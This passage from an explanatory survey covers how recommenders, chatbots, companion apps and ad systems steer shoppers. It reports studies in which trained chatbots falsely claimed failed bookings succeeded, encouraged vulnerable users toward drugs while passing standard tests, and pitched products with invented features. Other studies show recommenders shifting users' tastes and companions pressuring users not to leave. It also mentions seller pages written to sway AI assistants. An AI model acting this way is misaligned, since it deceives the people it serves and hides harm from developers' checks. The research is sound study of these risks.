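Buecheler and colleagues also had to control for the order of the products, since agents tended to pick whichever came first. If the product with the added sentence came first in half the trials, an agent that always picked the first product would choose it exactly half the time. The agent would seem to be weighing the sentence evenly against the price when it had ignored both. The researchers balanced the order and then calculated the price difference that would affect choices as much as being listed first. The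 platform controls the order, so it could sell first place to sellers.

The study covered seven models and more than 113,000 trials, but only two kinds of product, headphones and coffee machines. The models differed in which sentences affected their recommendations. The paired products had the same ratings and specifications, so little besides the added sentence could influence the choice. In a real shop, a sentence worth 20% in this test might matter much less against a rival with better reviews.

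Some sellers go further than sales copy and write web pages designed to sway AI assistants. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which such pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and disparage its competitors'. Each seller can gain from this, but as more sellers do it, the assistants recommend all of their products less often. Honest sellers then face pressure to join in, and customers get worse advice.

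AI assistants can also recommend fraudulent shops. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Small brands were affected most, perhaps because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones. The test doesn't show whether the fraudsters wrote their sites to influence chatbots or the chatbots failed to recognise ordinary scams.

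### Advertisements in agents' tools

A shopping agent may also use outside tools, such as a hotel search or a price-comparison service. Many of these connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format in which the agent sends a request and the tool returns text for the model to read. The company that runs the tool can put ads in that text.

In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues tried 332,130 internet addresses that might host such tools. About 101,000 responded without requiring a login, and 579 of those (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. The researchers sent harmless test queries to these 579, and 226 returned ads, for a total of 6,499 ads. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. The researchers also checked whether each ad named the advertiser, explained why it appeared, stated the commercial relationship and was distinguishable from ordinary results.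 About 42% of the ads met none of these four criteria, and about 65% of the links hid their destination address.

Most of the ads the researchers could trace came from the tool's owner, usually as affiliate links. These are ordinary product links with a code that earns the owner a commission if somebody buys. They don't necessarily distort recommendations. A tool for finding running shoes might list the five best pairs and earn a commission on whichever one the runner buys, or it might leave out a better pair because the shop that sells it pays no commission. The census recorded what the tools returned, so the researchers can't tell these cases apart from its data.

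The tools showed different ads when the purpose of a question changed. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of ads as the number of ads in both lists divided by the number of different ads across the two. This overlap averaged 0.94 when they repeated a question, and fell by 0.40 when they kept the subject but changed the purpose, typically from general interest to wanting to buy. Within each tool, ads were no more likely to carry a label when the query came from a buyer, although buyers need the labels most.

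The census found advertising in 0.57% of tools, but it didn't measure how often people use them. One popular shopping tool with ads could reach more customers than a thousand obscure ones without them. The researchers also couldn't inspect nearly 160,000 addresses that require a login, and they regard their figures as a lower bound.

Even a proper label may never reach the shopper, because the model reads it as text and may leave it out of its answer, as models often did with sponsored flights. Tool owners have another reason not to label ads, since a tool that does can lose sales to one that doesn't. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored", although the effect shrank when the system prompt said the agent worked for a booking platform.

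Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding standard fields to each paid item, stating that it is an ad, who paid for it, why it appeared and where its link leads. The shopper's app would display these fields regardless of what the model wrote. This would stop the model from dropping the label, but the tool's owner would still have to fill in the fields truthfully.

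## How training on clicks, sales and approval can produce manipulation

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody told a chatbot to favour certain products or paid to promote them. A system could also learn to manipulate people without any such instruction. Developers train many systems by reinforcing whatever led to a click, a sale or a thumbs-up. If misleading people produces more of these than serving them well does, training will push the system towards misleading them.

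### Reward over many visits

A shop's ranking score mostly estimates what a shopper will do on this visit, perhaps with a rough allowance for future business. A developer can go further and train the recommender to maximise its total reward over a series of visits. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and repeats those that earned more. Over n visits, the objective is:

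expected total reward = E[r(u₁, a₁) + r(u₂, a₂) + … + r(uₙ, aₙ)]

Here aₜ is what the system shows on visit t, uₜ is the user's state on that visit, including her tastes, and r is the reward, such as a click or the profit on a sale. E means the average over everything that depends on chance. The user's state on the second visit, u₂, depends partly on what the system showed on the first, a₁, so changing her is one way to raise the total.

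Suppose a shop compares two policies, or rules for choosing what to show. Policy A shows a runner the plain shoes she wants and earns 1.0 per visit. Policy B shows her limited editions on the first two visits, which she mostly ignores, and earns 0.6 each time. By the third visit she has begun to care about them, and B earns 1.3 per visit from then on.

| Total reward after visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
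|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Policy B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.4 |

B overtakes A at the fifth visit, so training over four visits selects A and training over five selects B. Developers often give later visits less weight. If each visit counts for a fixed fraction of the one before and the visits continue indefinitely, training selects B only when that fraction is above about 0.76.

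The runner may have found a hobby she loves or picked up an expensive habit. The reward is the same in both cases.

### Recommenders that change tastes

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. It might make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away the people it predicts badly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term in its title for such changes and tested when learning software causes them.

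In one test, a learner could take an extra half point now, or give it up and receive a whole extra point on the next step. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the current step's reward, so it should always have taken the half point, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added an outer loop, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often gave up the half point, because the loop compared results after several steps and so kept learners that happened to trade it for the larger reward later.

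A company could create a similar loop without meaning to. If it trains a recommender on single visits but keeps whichever version has the best monthly figures, it selects for long-run effects.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a news service that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Based on studies of social media, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side strengthens people's preference for their own side.

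The recommender, trained to maximise clicks over all 30 articles, used roughly the first quarter to identify which side a user favoured. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It then showed them left-wing articles for the second half, when they clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whose tastes it couldn't shift, got centrist articles.

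This resembles policy B, but the gain was small. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. The researchers still got the polarising strategy each time they repeated the training.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured such changes in taste and tried to prevent them. Their simulated users behaved more predictably when they held certain tastes, so a recommender could do better by inducing those tastes. The table shows how the recommended items scored when judged by three sets of tastes: those users ended up with at each step, those they started with, and those they would have developed if recommendations had been random, which stand in for natural change.

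| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, from items that users would originally have considered worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but it cut engagement by about 30%, to below the short-horizon level. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree.

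In all three simulations, the researchers designed the users so that recommendations could change their tastes. Carroll and colleagues also chose a set-up that would reveal the incentive. The simulations show that a system can learn through training to find and use such an effect where it exists, but they can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

Evidence from deployed recommenders is harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice, although YouTube and Meta had already worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations. Luo, Yao and Zhang found a lasting rise in engagement on a short-video platform, but it probably came from an interest that some users already had, not one the platform created. In their anchoring experiments, Adomavicius and colleagues chose the misleading ratings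 themselves rather than using ones a system had learned to produce.

To prove that training produced manipulation on a real platform, researchers would have to show that recommendations changed people's tastes and that training favored those recommendations because they did. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing the second part by checking whether the system would have made the same recommendation if recommendations couldn't affect tastes. Researchers can run this test in a simulation, by retraining the recommender on users with fixed tastes, but not on a real platform, because they can't stop customers' tastes from changing.

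### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

With chatbots, researchers can run the training themselves and read the resulting replies. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on those ratings.

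In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the chatbot's booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. When only 2% of users gave high ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. Nobody designed this personalisation; it emerged because that mixture of replies earned the most approval. The descriptions of the 2% included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues got the same result without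 those hints.

Harm to so few people is easy to miss. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might think the problem had gone away. The second was to use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but on the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead more often steered people away from making one, which is harder for a judge to recognise.

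No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. But the argument holds even if only a small minority of real users would rate manipulative replies highly. In the booking case, almost anyone would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked, and they might not learn that it wasn't until they got to the airport.

### Models trained to win sales

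Sales provide a similar signal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair, and the researchers trained each model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked pitches for new products against the original descriptions.

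| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

In one example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After training, the pitch praised the case's soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

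The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the effects sound larger than they do in the table. The 6.3% is the number of percentage points by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50% under one training method. The 14.0% is the relative rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60%, under the other method. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the rise is three or four extra misleading pitches, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

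Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Misrepresentation can't explain much of that preference, because even if every misleading pitch had won its comparison, the 2.6% of pitches that were misleading would have added only 1.3 points to a win rate of 50%. The rest must have come from wording that passed the check, as in the e-book experiments, where false claims were also rare. Qwen's results are odd in another way, because misrepresentation increased although the model hardly sold any better.

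El and Zou found larger effects when they trained models to write popular social media posts about news stories. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so competition for an audience evidently affects models differently.

### Engagement training in a real product

Meta trained a chatbot for engagement and released it to millions of people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where they can create AI characters and chat with them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta compared eight new versions of the model with a baseline in randomised seven-day tests between July 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% on Meta's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth.

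The study didn't measure manipulation, and characters following their instructions more closely could explain at least some of the gain. Over the same project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which would make the characters more enjoyable to talk to.

The source of the training reward also matters. Meta had models that predicted whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy and used them only to select training examples. The main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Williams and colleagues argue that annotators are harder to target than users, because a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. Some of Meta's annotators chatted with the characters themselves, which weakens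 that protection, and an annotator may also find a clingy reply engaging.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of emotional support. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, which gives the companies behind them a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave.

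GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a scripted goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes. They found emotional pressure in 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. They found none in the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

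To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
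|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five pressuring replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The hint worked by making people curious. In a follow-up experiment, people who received it expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral farewell. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that people continued after a pressuring reply. In about three-quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

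The average delay was short, at most 82 seconds longer than with a neutral farewell. Some extra messages are unsurprising, since a promise of one more thing invites an answer. The experiments didn't test whether people spent more money or came back more often. The tactic may also wear off. According to a summary of the research that the HBS AI Institute published for an August 2026 seminar, curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they sense an attempt to manipulate them.

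A company that tested all six replies in the table and kept the most profitable one would end up with the hint. The hint held people longest and didn't make them significantly more likely to want to quit, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The company would drop the needy and coercive replies because they put people off the app.

However, De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies came from training for engagement, the developers' instructions or something else. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which users had created. A possessive character may grab someone's arm because its creator wrote it that way. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but it differs from the other apps in much more than its training. A more direct test would send the same goodbyes to one company's model before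 and after engagement training. Meta could run this test, since it has 15 generations of the same product.

### Short horizons and measures of satisfaction

One proposed remedy is to reward a system only for the current visit. In the runner example, such a system would choose policy A. Simulations by Carroll and colleagues give this remedy some support. Their short-horizon recommender shifted tastes less than the long-horizon one, but still in the same direction. An outer loop can also reintroduce the long horizon.

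Krueger and colleagues tried to block the outer loop by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from its own changes. This brought behaviour close to normal in their simple tests but didn't work well in their simulated recommender.

A short horizon also does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to lie in conversations of one or two turns, because a false confirmation gets a thumbs-up right away.

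In some cases a longer horizon protects the customer. Suppose policy C earns 1.4 on the first visit by overselling a shoe, but only 0.7 on each later visit because the disappointed runner buys less. Training on a single visit would select C over A, but after three visits A is ahead by 3.0 to 2.8. So the right horizon depends on whether the system gains from sales that later disappoint people or from changing what they want.

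Developers can also ask people later whether they are satisfied, or count returns, complaints and cancellations. These checks would catch the false booking, since a traveller stranded at the airport would no longer give a thumbs-up. They might not catch the companion's hint, which didn't raise people's intention to quit. They might also miss a change in taste. If policy B has led the runner to want limited editions, she may sincerely report that she likes what the shop shows her.

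Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring recommendations against tastes the system didn't induce. But people's tastes also change for good reasons, and a penalty based on starting tastes would count against a shop that showed running shoes to someone who had just taken up running. Krueger and colleagues would therefore rather remove a system's incentive to change people than give it an incentive to keep them as they are. Scoring against random recommendations allows for some natural change, but people normally form their tastes by following friends, reading reviews and trying things, rather than by looking at random products. A log of clicks and purchases records little of that process.

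## How advertising systems sort people by sex and race

A system that predicts clicks can separate people by sex and race. It learns from past clicks which people respond to which ads, and those responses often differ between groups. It may therefore show an ad mostly to women even when the advertiser wanted everyone to see it.

The advertiser and the platform each decide part of who sees an ad. The advertiser targets an audience, for example by age, place or interests, or by uploading a list of customers. The platform then chooses who in that audience sees the ad, a step called delivery. In 2016, ProPublica journalists showed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting to exclude ethnic groups from housing ads. Facebook later stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*,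 point out that such limits don't restrict delivery. They may even give delivery more influence, because a broader audience leaves the platform more people to choose from.

### How the auction magnifies a difference

The auction for the running-shoe ads at the start multiplied each bid by the chance of a response. Meta, which owns Facebook, adds a term for quality. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as:

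total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is how likely a person is to respond to the ad, and the quality score rates the ad's content, including its picture and text. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta's software bid for them.

Suppose a shop bids $1 per click for an ad aimed at all adults. The platform predicts that women will click 2% of the time and men 1%, and rival ads are worth $0.015 per showing. Leaving aside ad quality, showing the shop's ad is worth $0.02 to a woman and $0.01 to a man. The ad therefore wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men, including the 1% of men who would have clicked. Its whole audience is women, even though they are only twice as likely as men to click.

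A bid of $1.60 would raise the ad's value for men to $0.016, enough to reach both sexes. Real audiences are seldom as one-sided as in this example, because predictions vary by person and rival bids change from moment to moment.

Competition between advertisers can skew an ad's audience even if men and women respond equally. Suppose both click 2% of the time, but rivals pay $0.025 to reach a woman and $0.015 to reach a man. A shop that bids between those prices will reach only men. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) use this to explain why over 20% more men than women saw an ad for careers in science and technology. The ad ran in 191 countries and was meant for both sexes, and women who saw it were more likely than men to click. Advertisers pay more to reach younger women, so a system that favors cheap views will show the ad to more men.

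According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click on Facebook cost about 12 cents, and women's clicks cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more than men's. That difference seems too small to explain why so many more men than women saw the ads. However, the prices an advertiser pays can understate how much more it would cost to reach women in general, because a system that avoids expensive auctions will mostly win cheap ones.

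### Neutral ads on Facebook

Advertisers with little money may lose the auctions to show ads to women. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

Prices can't explain the team's other results, because the ads being compared faced the same competition. The researchers ran them at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. An ad for bodybuilding still reached an audience that was over 75% male, and an ad for cosmetics reached one that was over 90% female.

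Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list it. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported. The people who saw an ad for a list of country albums were 80% white, compared with 13% for a list of hip-hop albums and 45% for a general list of the year's best albums.

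The picture had the most effect on whether men or women saw an ad. With no picture or text, men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad, and adding text changed little. When the researchers swapped the pictures six and a half hours into a campaign, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither group had significantly changed how often it clicked.

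To test whether ads would reach different audiences even if viewers couldn't react to the pictures, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image. Among all American users, ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests reached audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female interests. The visible versions gave similar results. Viewers couldn't have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and used them to predict who would be interested.

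The same thing happened with ads that linked to real job listings. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Women made up 85% of the audience for supermarket cashier jobs, and Black users made up 75% of the audience for taxi jobs. The audience for housing ads also varied by race, from about 51% Black for cheap houses to 73% for luxury rentals. An advertiser couldn't easily have guessed the housing result, because it doesn't fit an obvious stereotype about who can afford luxury. These figures describe the researchers' own ads, and other ads for the same jobs may reach different people.

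### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could defend showing a job ad to more men than women by arguing that more men are qualified for the job. American employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements. To account for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared ads for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery work for Domino's, whose drivers are 98% male, and for Instacart, where more than half are women. A system that considered only qualifications should show both ads to about the same mix of people.

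The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn with three different audiences, making nine comparisons per platform. All nine were significantly skewed on Facebook, where relatively more women saw the ad for the employer or industry that had more women. On LinkedIn, only one was significantly skewed, and it barely met the threshold. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result by chance about 37% of the time.

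LinkedIn may still have a smaller skew that the test missed. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31 to 44% of views. In the remaining samples, a gap of less than roughly 6 to 8 percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

In these tests, the researchers had asked the platforms to find people likely to apply. When they instead set the Facebook ads to reach as many people as possible, the gaps were smaller but still significant for each pair of jobs with at least two of the three audiences. Asking for likely applicants therefore seems to add to the skew, but an employer can't avoid it just by choosing a different goal.

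Men may also click on Domino's ads more often than women do. Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that users' past behaviour could have caused the skew. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have Facebook's predictions. The study rules out qualifications as the reason for the skew, but not a difference in interest.

### A government campaign on Google

For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that was advertising help for people starting businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency advertised on Google Search, where people see ads related to what they have just typed. Over 31 weeks in 2024, it had Google optimize one campaign for as many clicks as possible and another for visitors who would click again on useful links within the agency's website.

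Among people whose sex Google could infer, men received 55.0% of the views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, while women were slightly more likely to make the further click in the second. The campaigns' different goals may therefore explain their different audiences, though Corpus and Koenecke couldn't establish the cause. The skew was much smaller than in many of the Facebook tests, perhaps because people who search for business advice have already shown an interest in it.

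The researchers then split each campaign's budget equally between ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women. In the campaign for clicks, men still accounted for 52.2% of the views for almost exactly half the money. This implies a view by a woman cost about 10% more, which is consistent with Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

Splitting the budget this way also excluded everybody whose sex Google didn't know. Earlier research suggests that these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason to include them. Google doesn't let advertisers target them separately, so the researchers tried adding them to the men's and women's campaigns in turn. This cost less than targeting men and women alone, but men's share of the views was 54.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the original 55.0%.

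### The Dutch and French decisions

Two European equality bodies ruled in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory. The cases came from tests in which the campaign group Global Witness ran job ads on Facebook in six countries. According to a CNN report carried by the American television station KVIA, Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women.

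On 18 February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook reinforced gender stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute said Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this.

The Institute called this indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Nobody had to prove that Meta intended to treat women differently. The test results created a presumption of discrimination, and Meta failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. This helps complainants because they can't inspect the algorithm. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira notes that the Dutch rules are based on European equal treatment law, so a similar argument could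 succeed in other EU countries.

The French Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October. It recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to respond, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta rejected the ruling in November.

### Meta's remedy for housing ads

In the United States, Meta had already agreed in June 2022 to change ad delivery itself, as part of settling a government case over housing ads. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That sum was trivial for Meta. More importantly, the settlement required a new Variance Reduction System, which Meta launched for housing ads in 2023 and later voluntarily extended to job and credit ads.

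The system first calculates what share of an ad's views each group has received. It compares this with the group's share of all the ad views that people in the target audience received on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. If men received 40% of an ad's views and women 60%, but the comparison figures are 50% each, the variance is:

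½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to remove the difference. Meta shifts views by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. In the auction example, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for a viewer who is probably a man would let the shop's ad win. The part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not anybody's sex or race. It predicts which adjustment would bring the groups closer to their targets. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

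The agreement requires 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 views to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81.0% to meet the same limit by estimated race. The reviewer, Guidehouse, has confirmed that Meta met its targets, though sometimes narrowly. In one report, 81.3% of ads with at least 300 views met the limit for race, compared with the 80.1% required. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplies the totals Guidehouse uses in its calculations.

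Imana and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system from outside by running the same ads with and without the housing label that switches it on. They used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta can reject unlabelled housing ads. They made 18 comparisons for race and 18 for sex. Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, variance by race fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system, so there was less to correct.

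The researchers didn't have Meta's comparison figures, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system switched on. As a result, those ads may look closer to the target than they were. But the estimate can't explain why a label brought the audiences for such different ads closer together, so the system does seem to reduce skew by race.

Meta seems to limit racial skew in ad delivery much less strictly for job and credit ads, where it does so voluntarily, than for housing ads, where a settlement requires it. Black users made up 60 to 65% of the audience for the hair ad with no label, 55 to 60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and about 43 to 44% when they labelled it as housing. This test used only one ad.

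The system also raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.0%, and ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget. In four of six comparisons for the hair ad, both groups saw it less. Researchers call this levelling down, because it reduces inequality without giving the disadvantaged group more access.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises Meta's agreement for counting views instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as having equal views from men and women. The targets also give an ad with few views the same weight as an ad with many. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political ads that Meta could exempt about 79% of all views by leaving out the 19% of ads with the most views. They describe this as a loophole but give no evidence that Meta has used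 it.

As an alternative, they split a $20 budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Corpus and Koenecke found that splitting raised costs on Google, but they compared it with an ordinary campaign, which doesn't try to balance its audience. Platforms bar American advertisers from targeting housing, job or credit ads by sex, so Meta would have to split those campaigns for them.

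None of this affects most product advertising. Meta's system covers housing, job and credit ads, and Meta planned to add insurance and other financial products in 2025.

### Interest and lost opportunities

Facebook says its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in", Global Witness reports. For many products, that is reasonable. If country albums appeal to more white listeners than Black ones, showing ads for them equally to both groups would waste advertisers' money and viewers' attention. Ali and colleagues accept that the album ads may show the system working as intended, and they don't consider all skew wrong.

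However, a skewed audience doesn't prove that the group shown an ad more often is more interested in it. Women clicked on the science careers ad more often than men did, but fewer women saw it because showing them ads cost more. Facebook also skewed the audience for ads whose pictures were invisible to people. It had no reactions to those pictures to use, so it was guessing. Even when a prediction about men was accurate, it kept the shop's ad from the ten in every thousand men who would have clicked on it.

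How much this sorting matters depends on what people lose by missing an ad. A man who never sees a shampoo ad can still find shampoo in any supermarket. If the ad contains a 20% discount code, he may pay more than a woman who saw it, although the shop never set different prices for men and women. Missing an ad for a job, a flat or a cheaper loan can do him far more harm, because he may not hear of it any other way.

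People also have little chance to correct the system. Ali and colleagues point out that someone who wants to see ads aimed at other people can buy a magazine those people read. On Facebook, a woman can't tell that the software has predicted she won't be interested in lumber work, and she can't change that prediction. Because the system rarely shows her those ads, it collects little data that could correct the prediction, as with products that a shop rarely shows. Women who expect employers to reject them may also not click, which makes the prediction look accurate.

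A platform could separate interest from the other causes by first showing an ad to a random sample of the audience. If men and women in the sample clicked equally often, a difference in interest couldn't justify showing the ad mostly to men. Ali and colleagues suggest going further and delivering some ads at random for their whole run. Ebadolahi wants platforms to ask people which housing, job and credit ads they want to see. Random delivery would get advertisers fewer clicks for their money, which is probably worth it for job and housing ads but harder to justify for products like shampoo.

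## How AI assistants suggest products by stereotype

An AI assistant can suggest different products to shoppers based on their sex and race, even without a record of their clicks, because the text it learned from links groups of people with products. The shopper may state her sex or race, or the model may infer them from clues such as her name, dialect or past purchases. It then shifts its suggestions towards products that its training text associates with people like her.

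A language model can suggest products by stereotype without being instructed to. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) point out that a model bases its reply on everything in the prompt, including remarks unrelated to the request. If a runner signs her message "Emily", words that often appear near women's names, including some product names, become slightly more likely in the answer.

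### Guessing sex from a shopping list

A shop's AI assistant may be able to see a customer's past orders. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, tested whether language models can guess a buyer's sex from such a list. They used Amazon records from 2018 to 2022 that Americans had donated for research, and kept those of 3,449 people who identified as male or female and didn't share their account. These people had bought about 272 items each. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guessed each buyer's sex and gave a short reason.

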